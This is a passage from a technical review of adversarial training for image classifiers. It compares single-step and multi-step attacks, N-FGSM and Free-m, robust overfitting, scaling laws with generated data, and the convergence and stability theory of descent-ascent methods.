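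Nearly all of the saving came from making fewer passes, 30 per image instead of 92. Wong and colleagues therefore also tried replay on the short schedule, using Free-3 with the same compute as the single-step run. At a radius of 4/255, Free-3 reached 27.08% robust accuracy, or 27.81% with a longer ascent step, compared with 30.18% for single-step training. They caution that they did not tune the schedule for Free-3, but on this schedule, two passes on each of 15 sweeps gave higher robust accuracy than three passes on each of 10.

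The ImageNet runs provide little evidence about the effect of the random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the same schedule and found that FGSM from the clean image did not collapse at either radius. A single step was enough even without noise, probably because the loss is closer to linear within a small radius.

### How much the random start contributes

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also question whether the noise matters on CIFAR-10. Clipping shortens many of the perturbations that start from noise. For a step of size α, the average squared change per input value is

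ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

At α = 1.25ε the mean squared change is 0.79ε², so the typical change is 0.89ε, or about 7 levels at a radius of 8. FGSM from the clean image moves every value by the full 8 levels. They therefore trained with FGSM from the clean image but shortened its step to 7 levels. With early stopping, this reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% from the random start and 36.35% from FGSM with the full step. The difference between the shortened step and the random start is smaller than the variation between runs.

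This result weakens Wong and colleagues' explanation but not their practical claim, since one step still gives about 45% robust accuracy at this radius. That claim does fail in other settings. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, the random start with a step of 1.25ε worked up to a radius of 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) found that the same method could also fail at 8/255, with robust accuracy of zero for a wide network trained on CIFAR-10 and practically zero for the 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-100.

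### Stronger noise without clipping

De Jorge and colleagues kept the single ascent step but changed how it combines with the noise. Their method, N-FGSM, draws noise η from a range twice as wide as the radius and takes a full step from the noisy image:

δ = η + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), with each value of η between −2ε and 2ε

N-FGSM does not clip the sum of the noise and the attack step, so at a radius of 8 levels a pixel value can change by as much as 24. In testing, the network still has to resist only perturbations of up to 8 levels. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, like a random crop. They therefore regard the noisy image as the training image and measure the attack's radius from it instead of from the original.

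Clipping around the original image would cancel much of the ascent step, which otherwise always has its full length. Suppose the trainer drew noise between −16 and 16 levels, took a step of 8 and clipped the result to the range from −8 to 8. A quarter of the values would already be at or beyond the limit in the gradient's direction, so the step would not change them. On average, the step would move a value by only 4 levels. With clipping, more noise would make the perturbation more random and less adversarial, and de Jorge and colleagues did measure lower robust accuracy with clipping, especially when the noise was strong.

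They compared N-FGSM with other methods on an 18-layer network, using Wong and colleagues' fast schedule and the same PGD-50 attack with ten restarts. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, averaged over three runs. Each network was trained and tested at the same radius.

| Radius | Random-start FGSM | Free-8 | N-FGSM | 2-step | 10-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 78.64 | 74.27 | 79.43 | 79.55 | 79.47 |
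| 4/255 | 66.12 | 62.47 | 67.09 | 67.62 | 68.29 |
| 6/255 | 54.87 | 53.18 | 56.62 | 57.39 | 58.85 |
| 8/255 | 46.08 | 46.03 | 48.12 | 49.58 | 51.33 |
| 10/255 | 0.00 | 39.87 | 41.56 | 43.30 | 45.02 |
| 12/255 | 0.00 | 22.99 | 36.43 | 38.13 | 39.93 |
| 14/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 32.11 | 22.89 | 36.02 |
| 16/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 27.67 | 9.60 | 32.22 |

N-FGSM's main advantage is that it did not collapse at any of these radii, whereas even 2-step training became unreliable at 14/255 and above. It also makes much larger perturbations than random-start FGSM, typically changing each value by 1.53ε instead of 0.89ε. Single-step training can therefore be stable without small perturbations.

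N-FGSM's two-point gain over random-start FGSM at 8/255 is less impressive because clean accuracy fell from 84.05% to 80.58%. When de Jorge and colleagues shortened N-FGSM's step to 6 levels, its clean accuracy rose to 84.49%, but its robust accuracy fell to 44.44%, below random-start FGSM's 46.08%. At this radius, on this network, N-FGSM seems to trade clean accuracy for robustness.

The comparison with 10-step training is fairer, since both networks classified about 81% of clean images correctly at 8/255. N-FGSM was 3.2 points less robust at that radius and 4.6 points less robust at 16/255. The loss from using a single step depends heavily on the dataset. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it was 8.3 points at 8/255 and 11.5 points at 12/255.

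Longer training did not bring N-FGSM up to the 10-step score of 51.33% on CIFAR-10. A conventional long schedule raised its best score only from 48.12% to 48.48%, and robust accuracy had dropped to 36.56% by the end of training. Training at a radius of 12/255 and testing at 8/255 raised robust accuracy to 50.23%, but clean accuracy fell to 71.46%. Adding a penalty from GAT, another single-step method, worked better, with 51.80% robust and 78.28% clean accuracy.

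AutoAttack lowered N-FGSM's scores to 44.36% at 8/255 and 19.00% at 16/255. The drop at the larger radius is almost nine points, so the PGD figures in the lower rows of the table probably overstate robustness. De Jorge and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on their multi-step networks, but Pan and Yao later tested N-FGSM and multi-step training under the same attacks.

N-FGSM takes two passes per update and 10-step training takes eleven, so N-FGSM needs 18% of the compute when both run for the same number of epochs. De Jorge and colleagues describe the 10-step attack as needing ten times as much compute, but that figure leaves out the pass for the weight update, which both methods need. Two-step training takes three passes, so it needs 50% more compute than N-FGSM. At 8/255 it was 1.5 points more robust, which closes about half of the gap between N-FGSM and 10-step training at that radius.

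N-FGSM's default settings worked in most experiments, but not all. On SVHN at 12/255, it needed noise of up to 3ε, and with a wide network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it needed up to 4ε. With a wide network on SVHN, it needed a shorter ascent step at the two largest radii.

On ImageNet, adding noise made little difference until FGSM without it failed. At 2/255, FGSM from the clean image reached 38.21% robust accuracy, random-start FGSM 36.86% and N-FGSM 38.07%. At 6/255, FGSM from the clean image fell to 0.08%, while random-start FGSM reached 16.49% and N-FGSM 17.12%. N-FGSM's small lead over the random start may come from tuning, because de Jorge and colleagues trained it with a modified learning-rate schedule that they found by accident while debugging. They report that the schedule did not help the other two methods.

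Both changes are still used in SORA, the 2026 method of Teymourian and colleagues, which starts from random noise and leaves the perturbation unclipped. But SORA draws a different step size for each input value and adjusts the range of those sizes during training.

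## The case for spending the compute elsewhere

Some researchers think the choice of attack matters less than how the trainer uses the rest of the compute. Compute saved on ascent steps can be used to train on more images or to train a larger network, and stopping a run at the right moment adds robustness without using more compute.

This view can mean that extra ascent steps add less robustness than the same compute would add elsewhere, or that one or two steps make a network about as robust as ten. The second claim implies the first, but not the other way around. Going from ten steps to twenty may waste compute even if going from ten to one makes the network much less robust.

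### Robust overfitting

Ordinary training can usually continue until the training error is close to zero without hurting accuracy on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while the robust loss on training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. The decline takes many epochs and leaves much of the robustness in place, whereas catastrophic overfitting removes nearly all of it at once.

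These are their results for networks trained and tested against PGD, in percent.

| Dataset | Radius | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a published robust network. Its robust accuracy varied widely over the last five epochs, so the 14.5% is only a rough average.

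The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy. Choosing that epoch by its score on the test images would bias the result, so Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and used those instead. With an 18-layer network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% when they chose by test score. Attacking 1,000 images with ten steps after every epoch adds about 2% to the compute of 10-step training, and stopping soon after the peak saves far more than that.

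Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. The TRADES loss had seemed a large improvement on PGD training, with a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 at an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran the published code, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and fell to 49.4% by the end of training. Plain PGD training, stopped early and tested on the same architecture with the same 20-step attack, reached 57.7%. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping alone can match nearly all the gains reported for newer algorithms.

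Rice and colleagues gained 8.2 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by stopping training early. Wong and colleagues gained 4.6 points by going from one ascent step to seven, which took more than five times as long. But Rice and colleagues used a ten-step attack in their standard CIFAR-10 runs, so their result does not show that a weaker attack would have done as well. They observed robust overfitting in single-step training too, so early stopping helps both fast and multi-step methods. Robust overfitting also casts doubt on older tables that compare a short run of a fast method with a long multi-step run, because the long run had probably overfitted.

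Other standard remedies worked less well than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried penalizing large weights, masking out part of each image, and blending pairs of images. With the best settings for each, robust accuracy at the end of training was between 44.8% and 51.2%, compared with 53.1% from early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline either, and they lowered peak robust accuracy.

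Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs labeled by an ordinary classifier, and the best checkpoint's robust accuracy rose to 59.8%. Wider networks also reached higher peaks, although their robust accuracy still declined afterwards. More passes through the same 50,000 images therefore bring little gain, and spare compute is better used on new images or a larger network.

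### How robustness grows with compute

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources used in training, to measure how much more data and larger networks can improve robustness. They trained eight wide networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of the CIFAR-10 classes. Almost every image appeared only once in a run, so longer runs used more data. The images came from generative models of varying quality, measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better).

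The formula for the loss on attacked test images is

L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E remains however large both become. For perfect images, with an FID of 0, the fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. For the best generator, with an FID of 1.65, B falls to about 7.5 and E rises to about 0.56, so images of lower quality raise the floor and each additional image removes less of the loss.

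A second fit converts loss into robust accuracy under a 40-step attack, with each 0.01 drop in loss adding about 0.75 percentage points. The loss floors of 0.56 and 0.48 correspond to robust accuracies of about 84% and 90%. No amount of compute would exceed these accuracies with these methods, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even approaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations.

Part of the remaining error may come from the test itself. Three members of the research team also often misclassified the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. If they had classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed their labeled class. Three people are a small sample, but their average is close to the limit the formula predicts.

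The two exponents are nearly equal, so extra compute should go about equally to network size and data. With ten times the compute, both should grow about threefold. But the balance depends on image quality. A separate fit to images from the worst generator (FID 35.54) suggests that network size should grow much faster than the data.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this advice against the previous record on CIFAR-10, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). That network had 267 million weights and reached 70.69% under AutoAttack. By their formula, it was too large for its training budget. With the same budget, they trained a network of 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.59%. The smaller network also takes less than a third of the compute to run. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same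 predicted loss.

### Trading attack steps for images

All these runs used ten ascent steps, so the scaling law does not directly measure what an ascent step is worth. But the cost figures in the same study make it possible to estimate what the compute would buy elsewhere. Taking one forward computation as the unit, Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 per training image:

- 20 for the attack, because each ascent step needs a forward computation and a backward one of about equal size.
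- 1 for the output on the clean image, which the TRADES attack uses as its reference.
- 6 for the weight update, which involves both the clean and the perturbed image.

Ordinary training needs 3 units of compute per image. Training with a K-step attack needs 2K + 7, which is 27 for ten steps, 11 for two and 9 for one. With the same compute, a trainer who uses one step instead of ten can therefore train on three times as many images.

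The second term of the scaling law gives the value of those images, and the table shows the gains in percentage points for images from the best generator, in a small run and a large one. This assumes that training on an image helps the network as much with a short attack as with a long one.

| Ascent steps | Images, small run | Predicted gain | Images, large run | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
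| 10 | 5 million | – | 100 million | – |
| 2 | 12.3 million | 3.0 | 245 million | 1.5 |
| 1 | 15 million | 3.6 | 300 million | 1.8 |

The assumption is too generous, because a shorter attack also lowers robustness. In de Jorge and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, robustness was 1.8 points lower with two attack steps than with ten, and 3.2 points lower with their single-step method, N-FGSM. After subtracting those losses, the small run is 1.2 points ahead with two steps and 0.4 ahead with one, while the large run is 0.3 points behind with two steps and 1.4 behind with one.

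These estimates are rough because the losses come from an 18-layer network trained only on the original images. But they suggest that short attacks are most attractive when data is scarce relative to what the budget could use. As the dataset grows, each new image adds less, and the ascent steps become a comparatively good use of compute. This supports the claim about marginal value for small runs, but not the claim that a single step is good enough in large ones.

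The trade also requires new images. If the trainer has only the original 50,000, the saved compute goes to more passes over them, which leads to robust overfitting. Generating images also takes compute, which the count of 27 leaves out. The best generator takes 20 steps per image and runs its network at least once per step, so each image takes at least as many forward computations as a ten-step attack, though on a different network. That compute is easier to justify when many training runs share the same generated images.

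### What the leading networks used

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks published networks by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network ranked first on CIFAR-10. The networks compared here are that one, their smaller one and the previous record holder.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Generated images (millions) | Ascent steps | Training compute (operations) | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
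|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 300 | 10 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 | 300 | 10 | about 2 × 10²⁰ | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 50 | 10 | about 2 × 10²⁰ | 93.25 | 70.69 |

The compute figures follow from Bartoldson and colleagues' rule that training takes about 7,822 operations per weight per image. The top network used roughly seven times as much compute as the second one in the table and gained 2.1 points. By the same rule, it used about 700 times as much compute as a 53-million-weight network would need for 100 epochs on the original dataset.

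*MeanSparse* (2024), in which another team added an operator to the top network after its training, is second on the leaderboard at 73.10%. A redesigned WideResNet-70-16, trained on 50 million generated images and also with ten steps, is fourth at 71.07%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the standard WideResNet-70-16 first at 42.66%, also trained on 50 million generated images.

Generated data seems to explain much of the progress. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has several entries for the standard WideResNet-70-16, which allows a comparison on one architecture:

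- 57.14% with no additional images (2020).
- 64.20% with 1 million generated images (2021).
- 66.10% with 100 million generated images (2021).
- 70.69% with 50 million images from a better generator (2023).

The training recipes also changed between these entries, so the data cannot explain the whole difference, but the last two entries suggest that image quality matters at least as much as quantity. The best CIFAR-10 network trained without generated or other extra images, a WideResNet-34-20, reached 58.09%. Free-m, YOPO and the early single-step methods all scored between 41% and 45%, close to the original multi-step network's 44.04%.

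So the differences between attacks are small compared with the 30 points that separate the early networks from the leading one. The teams with the largest budgets have nevertheless kept the ten-step attack. That is consistent with the claim that steps beyond about ten add too little robustness to justify the compute, but it isn't evidence that one step would be enough, since none of the leading networks was trained with a one-step attack.

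Similar work has begun on ImageNet. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) enlarged both the networks and the generated dataset and reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. A large supply of generated images does not by itself prevent overfitting, however. They observed oscillations in the loss that led to overfitting and had to change their training strategy to reduce them.

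### Do generated images inflate the scores?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that part of this progress may be an artifact. They found that large generated datasets resemble the test images more closely than the original training images do, and that the test images with the closest matches benefited most. Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, which they describe as near-duplicates of the test images, could give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

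They argue that a generator that produces enough images will produce some that look like almost any image of the same kind, including those in the test set. They do not accuse anyone of training on the test set. The 1% result also can't be used to save compute, because selecting those images requires the test set.

An earlier experiment suggests a more favorable reading, that realistic images may be better training data in general and would naturally resemble the test images as well. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) ranked 6 million generated images by how hard they were for a robust classifier to tell from real ones, and split them into ten equal groups. It then trained an 18-layer network on the original images plus one group at a time. Robust accuracy was up to 4 points higher with the most realistic group than with the least realistic one.

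New photographs from the same source as CIFAR-10 could help distinguish the two explanations. If the generated images densely cover the whole range of CIFAR-10 photographs, the new photographs should also have close matches, and the robustness would carry over. If the matches are unusually close for this particular test set, accuracy under attack should fall on a new test set from that source. A drop on photographs from a different source would be compatible with both explanations. The scaling law has the same weakness, since Bartoldson and colleagues measured every loss on the CIFAR-10 test images.

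Pan and Yao ban generated and other outside images from their benchmark of fast methods. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of the attack, but it also excludes the main alternative use for the compute that a short attack saves.

### Starting from a trained network

A trainer can also save compute by starting from a network that already classifies images well. In adversarial fine-tuning, the trainer takes the weights from ordinary training, often on a larger dataset, and replaces the output layer if the classes differ. The trainer then runs adversarial training, usually for far fewer epochs than it would need from random weights. The idea is that the network has already learned useful features, so adversarial training only has to make them resistant to perturbations.

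By Bartoldson and colleagues' figures, 100 epochs of 10-step adversarial training take 2,700 forward computations per image. Ninety ordinary epochs followed by ten adversarial ones take 540, a fifth as much. If someone has already published a network trained the ordinary way, only the ten adversarial epochs are left, and they take 270.

Experiments are needed to show how few adversarial epochs are enough. The closest controlled evidence so far is *TAET*, which gained robustness by using ordinary training for the first 40 of its 100 epochs. Replacing 40 adversarial epochs is a much smaller change than replacing 90, and *TAET* used the same dataset in both phases.

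RobustBench allows an indirect comparison between pretraining on other data and adversarial training on more images. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reached 54.92% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained WideResNet-28-10. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used the same architecture but added its extra images directly to adversarial training, and reached 59.53%. The gap suggests that pretraining does not replace adversarial training on more images, though the two papers also differ in other ways.

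Fine-tuning also reduces how much compute a faster attack can save. When all 100 epochs are adversarial, going from ten ascent steps to one cuts the compute by two thirds. With 90 ordinary epochs and ten adversarial ones, the same change cuts it by one third.

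## Does updating both sides at once solve the same problem?

Free-m changes the weights before the attack on a minibatch has finished, so it could converge to different weights than multi-step training does, or fail to converge. Optimization researchers call such methods gradient descent-ascent because they update the weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it.

### Simultaneous and alternating updates

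Let g(θ, δ) be the loss at weights θ and perturbation δ, with a descent step size η and an ascent step size α. Simultaneous descent-ascent computes both gradients at the same point:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∇θ g(θₜ, δₜ) and δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + α · ∇δ g(θₜ, δₜ)

Alternating descent-ascent uses the new weights θₜ₊₁ in the second formula. GDmax solves the inner maximization completely before every descent step.

Free-m updates the model and the perturbation simultaneously, using gradients from a single backward pass. Unlike the textbook version of simultaneous updates, it uses only the sign of the input gradient, clips the result, and switches to new images after m updates. Multi-step training approximates GDmax. Single-step training alternates between the two updates, starting with the perturbation, but it starts a new perturbation for every minibatch.

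### An example with one weight

The methods already behave differently on g(θ, δ) = θδ, the product in Cevher's counterexample, which optimization papers usually write as f(x, y) = xy. The two gradients are δ and θ. If both steps have size η, the simultaneous update is

θ′ = θ − ηδ and δ′ = δ + ηθ

Squaring and adding gives θ′² + δ′² = (1 + η²)(θ² + δ²), so the distance from the balance point (0, 0) grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step. With η = 0.1, it grows by 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of about 145 after 1,000 steps. A smaller step slows the outward spiral but never reverses it.

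The alternating update replaces θ with θ′ in the second formula, which keeps the quantity θ² + δ² − ηθδ constant. For η below 2, the points with a given value of this quantity form an ellipse, so the pair (θ, δ) circles the balance point without converging to it or diverging.

Adversarial training limits the perturbation. If δ must stay between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is |θ|, so the best weight is zero. These are the long-run results for η = 0.1, starting from θ = 0.95 and δ = 1.

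| Update | Limit on δ | Long-run range of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, equal step sizes | none | grows without bound |
| Alternating, equal step sizes | none | about −1.35 to 1.35 |
| Simultaneous, equal step sizes | −1 to 1 | about −1.1 to 1.1 |
| Simultaneous, full-radius sign steps | −1 to 1 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Full maximization | −1 to 1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

Clipping stops the cycle from growing but does not remove it. A perturbation that reacts quickly nearly does. With the full-radius sign steps of Free-m, δ reverses within two updates after θ changes sign, so θ overshoots only slightly. The last two ranges both shrink in proportion to η, so a decaying learning rate would take them to zero. With full maximization, θ still bounces around the kink at zero, as *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* found for the small weights of linear classifiers. In the third row, shrinking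 both steps equally does not help, because the range is roughly proportional to √(η/α) and narrows only if descent slows relative to ascent.

Unlike θδ, the loss of a real network also curves in δ. Adding −δ²/4 makes the loss bend downward in δ, and at η = 0.1 the simultaneous updates spiral inward by about 2% per step. Adding +δ²/4 instead makes them spiral outward by about 3% per step until δ reaches its limit. A network's loss can bend either way depending on the image and the perturbation, so we can't predict what Free-m will do from θδ alone. Free-8 also makes only eight updates before the images change, so a slow spiral has little time to develop.

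### When descent-ascent provably converges

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, proved that simultaneous updates can work when the loss is concave in the inner variable, meaning that it forms a single dome or plateau. The loss may have any number of valleys in the weights. Their stronger result requires strong concavity, where the dome curves downward by at least some amount μ everywhere. Let ℓ bound how quickly the gradients change, and let κ = ℓ/μ. With an ascent step of order 1/ℓ and a descent step of order 1/(κ²ℓ), the method reaches weights where the gradient of the worst-case loss is at most γ within a number of updates of order

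(κ²ℓΔ + κℓ²D²) / γ²

Here Δ is how far the worst-case loss starts above its minimum, and D is the width of the allowed set of perturbations.

The ascent step size must be larger than the descent step size by a factor of order κ². Strong concavity guarantees a single best perturbation, which moves at most κ times as far as the weights do. If the weights move slowly enough, one ascent step per update can track this perturbation, and the remaining error stays small compared with the progress on the weights.

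Without strong concavity, several perturbations can maximize the loss, and a tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation from one end of the allowed set to the other. The worst-case loss still changes slowly, so Lin and colleagues track how far the attack's loss falls below the maximum instead of the attack's distance from the worst perturbation. Their proof needs on the order of 1/γ⁶ updates and a step ratio of order 1/γ⁴. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number of updates by 64, compared with 4 under strong concavity. Because the worst-case loss can have kinks without strong concavity, γ here is the tolerance on the gradient of a smoothed version.

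Both guarantees establish only that at some point training reaches weights where the worst-case loss is nearly flat, which is not necessarily where it is lowest. The algorithm returns weights picked at random from the whole run. Neither guarantee covers the weights from the last update, which are the ones a trainer normally keeps.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They penalized the squared length of the perturbation instead of limiting it, because a heavy enough penalty makes the inner problem strongly concave. Taking one ascent step per update, with a step size 20 times that of descent, gave better test accuracy in the same time than taking 20 ascent steps. The 20-step baseline also used a descent step 20 times as large as the one-step method's, so the number of ascent steps was not the only difference.

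With the usual hard limit on δ, adversarial training is not a concave problem even for a linear classifier, although they name it as a typical one. The logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y · w · (x + δ))) is convex in δ, so it has its maximum at a corner of the allowed box. A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input, and cross-entropy is convex in the output scores, so the loss is convex in δ within each region and can bend downward only at the boundaries between regions. The many separate maxima that Mądry and colleagues found fit this description better than they fit a concave loss.

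Without concavity, the guarantee no longer applies, but Free-m doesn't necessarily fail, since a single ascent step still solves the inner problem for a linear classifier. Finding the global solution is NP-hard for general problems that are neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbation, as *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics for Solving Nonconvex Min-Max Problems* (2021) notes, so no efficient method is expected to solve all of them. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) describes a tight convergence rate for Free-m's updates as an open question. Free-m does pair very fast ascent with slow descent, as Lin and colleagues' proofs require, and this is the closest thing it has to theoretical support.

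### Stability and the gap between training and test

Even a perfect solution on the training images may do poorly on new ones. Some researchers argue that simultaneous updates have an advantage here because the resulting network depends less on any single training image.

The analysis uses algorithmic stability, which compares two networks trained on sets that differ in one image. If their expected losses differ by at most s on every input, then the expected loss on new images exceeds the loss on training images by at most s. This is because a training image and a new image from the same source differ only in whether they were in the training set, and stability limits how much that can change the loss.

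Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, applied this idea to min-max problems. For a loss that is strongly concave in the inner variable, with step sizes that shrink over time, they proved upper bounds on the gap after T updates on n training examples. Over a long enough run, simultaneous updates have a better bound than full maximization if the ratio of ascent to descent step size is below κ²/4. For example, if κ = 10 and the constant in the step-size schedule times ℓ is 0.5, the bound grows as T^0.5/n for simultaneous updates with equal step sizes and as T^0.75/n for full maximization. With a ratio of 100, the bound for simultaneous updates grows as T^0.85/n, which is faster than for full maximization.

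This condition is in tension with the one for convergence. Lin and colleagues need a ratio of order κ² so that the attack keeps up with the model, while Farnia and Ozdaglar's advantage depends on the attack not reacting too strongly. The proofs don't contradict each other, because they leave constants open and use different step-size schedules, but fast ascent may not give both benefits.

Simultaneous updates can also generalize badly. Farnia and Ozdaglar found that on problems like θδ, the generalization gap can grow by a factor of √(1 + η²) per step, the same rate as the outward spiral. In a test with 1,000 random data points, the gap grew exponentially for 15,000 updates until the variables reached their limits, and then oscillated. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2021) showed that stopping early enough avoids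 this in problems that are convex in one variable and concave in the other, and gives an error of order 1/√n for n data points.

For deep networks, Farnia and Ozdaglar's evidence came from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Training and test losses stayed close for 100,000 updates with one ascent step per descent step, but began to separate after about 30,000 with 100 ascent steps. The 100-step setup also used an ascent learning rate five times as high, and neither setup involved perturbed images.

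Lei and colleagues object that the 2020 analysis covers a weaker kind of gap than claimed. The analysis assumes an adversary who must choose one response for the average over all training runs, whereas a real attacker sees the finished network before choosing. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) identifies the strong concavity assumption as a limitation and derives bounds that depend on the data distribution and grow with the radius.

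### The bounds for Free-m

Cheng and colleagues avoid both objections by measuring stability on the worst-case loss of each image, which lets the attacker respond to the finished network, and by not assuming concavity. Their algorithm draws a new random perturbation for each minibatch, while the original Free-m carries over the perturbation from the previous minibatch.

The argument follows the distance d between the weights of two networks whose training sets differ in one image. Suppose the trainer solves the inner maximization exactly. Even a tiny difference in the weights could then make the worst perturbation jump from one side of the allowed range to the other, on images that both training sets contain. After one update, the expected distance is at most

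(1 + ηβ) · d + 2ηβε + 2ηL/n

β limits how fast the gradients change, and L limits their size. The last term comes from the one replaced image and shrinks as n grows. The middle term comes from the jumps and doesn't depend on n. With β = L = 1, a radius of 0.5 and 50,000 images, it is about 25,000 times as large as the last term.

A single gradient step on δ can't jump in this way, because nearby weights give nearby gradients and so nearby perturbations. In Free-m, new differences therefore enter only through the replaced image, although the repeated steps magnify them. This leads to bounds of the following order:

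- Full maximization: (T/n)^(a/(a+1)), with a = βc
- Free-m: T^(b/(b+1))/n, with b = βc · (1 + βc/m + αεψβ)^(m−1)

Here c sets the scale of the shrinking learning rate, α is the ascent step as a fraction of the radius, and 1/ψ is the smallest length of the input gradient. If T grows in proportion to n, the first bound stays constant as the number of images grows, while the second shrinks to zero.

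The proofs assume a loss between 0 and 1, a limit on the overall length of the perturbation instead of on each pixel, smooth gradients and a descent step that shrinks as 1/t. ReLU networks don't have smooth gradients, and ordinary learning-rate schedules don't follow 1/t. The proofs also assume that the input gradient never vanishes. Cheng and colleagues checked this and found that the gradient's length stayed above roughly 0.001.

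That figure weakens the result considerably because it makes ψ about 1,000. For Free-4 at a radius of 0.5, with full-radius steps and β = c = 1, b is then about 10⁸. The predicted advantage over full maximization is a factor of order T^(−1/(b+1)), which is practically 1 for any realistic T. With L = 1 as well, a batch size of 128 and 78,200 updates, the complete formulas give about 50 for Free-4 and 28 for full maximization. The loss can't exceed 1, so neither number constrains the actual gap, and Free-4 gets the larger value, contrary to the predicted advantage.

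The comparison also depends on treating the multi-step attack as an exact maximizer. Ten PGD steps are a chain of gradient steps, so the same reasoning could give them a bound that shrinks with n, though with large constants. Cheng and colleagues prove such a bound for single-step training, which does not update both sides at once, so their argument is more about limited ascent than about simultaneous updates.

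Xing and colleagues (2021) showed that the instability can occur. They constructed a smooth, convex loss for which full maximization with a constant step size drives the two sets of weights apart by at least order √T + T/n. More data doesn't reduce the √T term. The example doesn't establish whether image classifiers have such a loss.

### What the experiments on the gap show

Cheng and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and a 50-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet at 4/255. They kept the number of weight updates roughly equal, so Free-m made fewer passes through the data. These are accuracies under PGD in percent, with the gap in percentage points.

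| Training | Sweeps | CIFAR-10 train | CIFAR-10 test | Gap | Tiny-ImageNet train | Tiny-ImageNet test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step | 200 | 95.1 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 100.0 | 13.9 | 86.1 |
| Single-step | 200 | 81.4 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 100.0 | 13.5 | 86.5 |
| Free-2 | 100 | 37.9 | 28.2 | 9.7 | 99.2 | 12.3 | 86.9 |
| Free-4 | 50 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 17.4 | 99.8 | 14.5 | 85.3 |
| Free-8 | 25 | 55.6 | 48.2 | 7.4 | 60.2 | 15.7 | 44.5 |
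| Free-10 | 20 | 52.7 | 46.9 | 5.8 | 39.5 | 16.8 | 22.7 |

On CIFAR-10, Free-8 reduced the gap by 44 points compared with 10-step training. Lower training accuracy accounts for 39.5 of those points and higher test accuracy for 4.5. Free-2 also had a small gap, but only because it was not very robust on either set.

The number of sweeps alone explains much of this pattern. On Tiny-ImageNet, Free-2 and Free-4 updated both sides at once and still had almost the same gap as 10-step training. The gap narrowed sharply only with 25 sweeps or fewer. The theory predicts comparable gaps for single-step training and Free-m, but the single-step gap was much larger on CIFAR-10 after 200 sweeps. The 10-step network also trained for 200 sweeps, long enough for severe robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped 10-step network of the same depth scored about five points higher than Free-8, though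 the training setups were not identical. As with the original Free-m results, there is no 10-step run of 25 sweeps to separate the effect of the update rule from that of the schedule.

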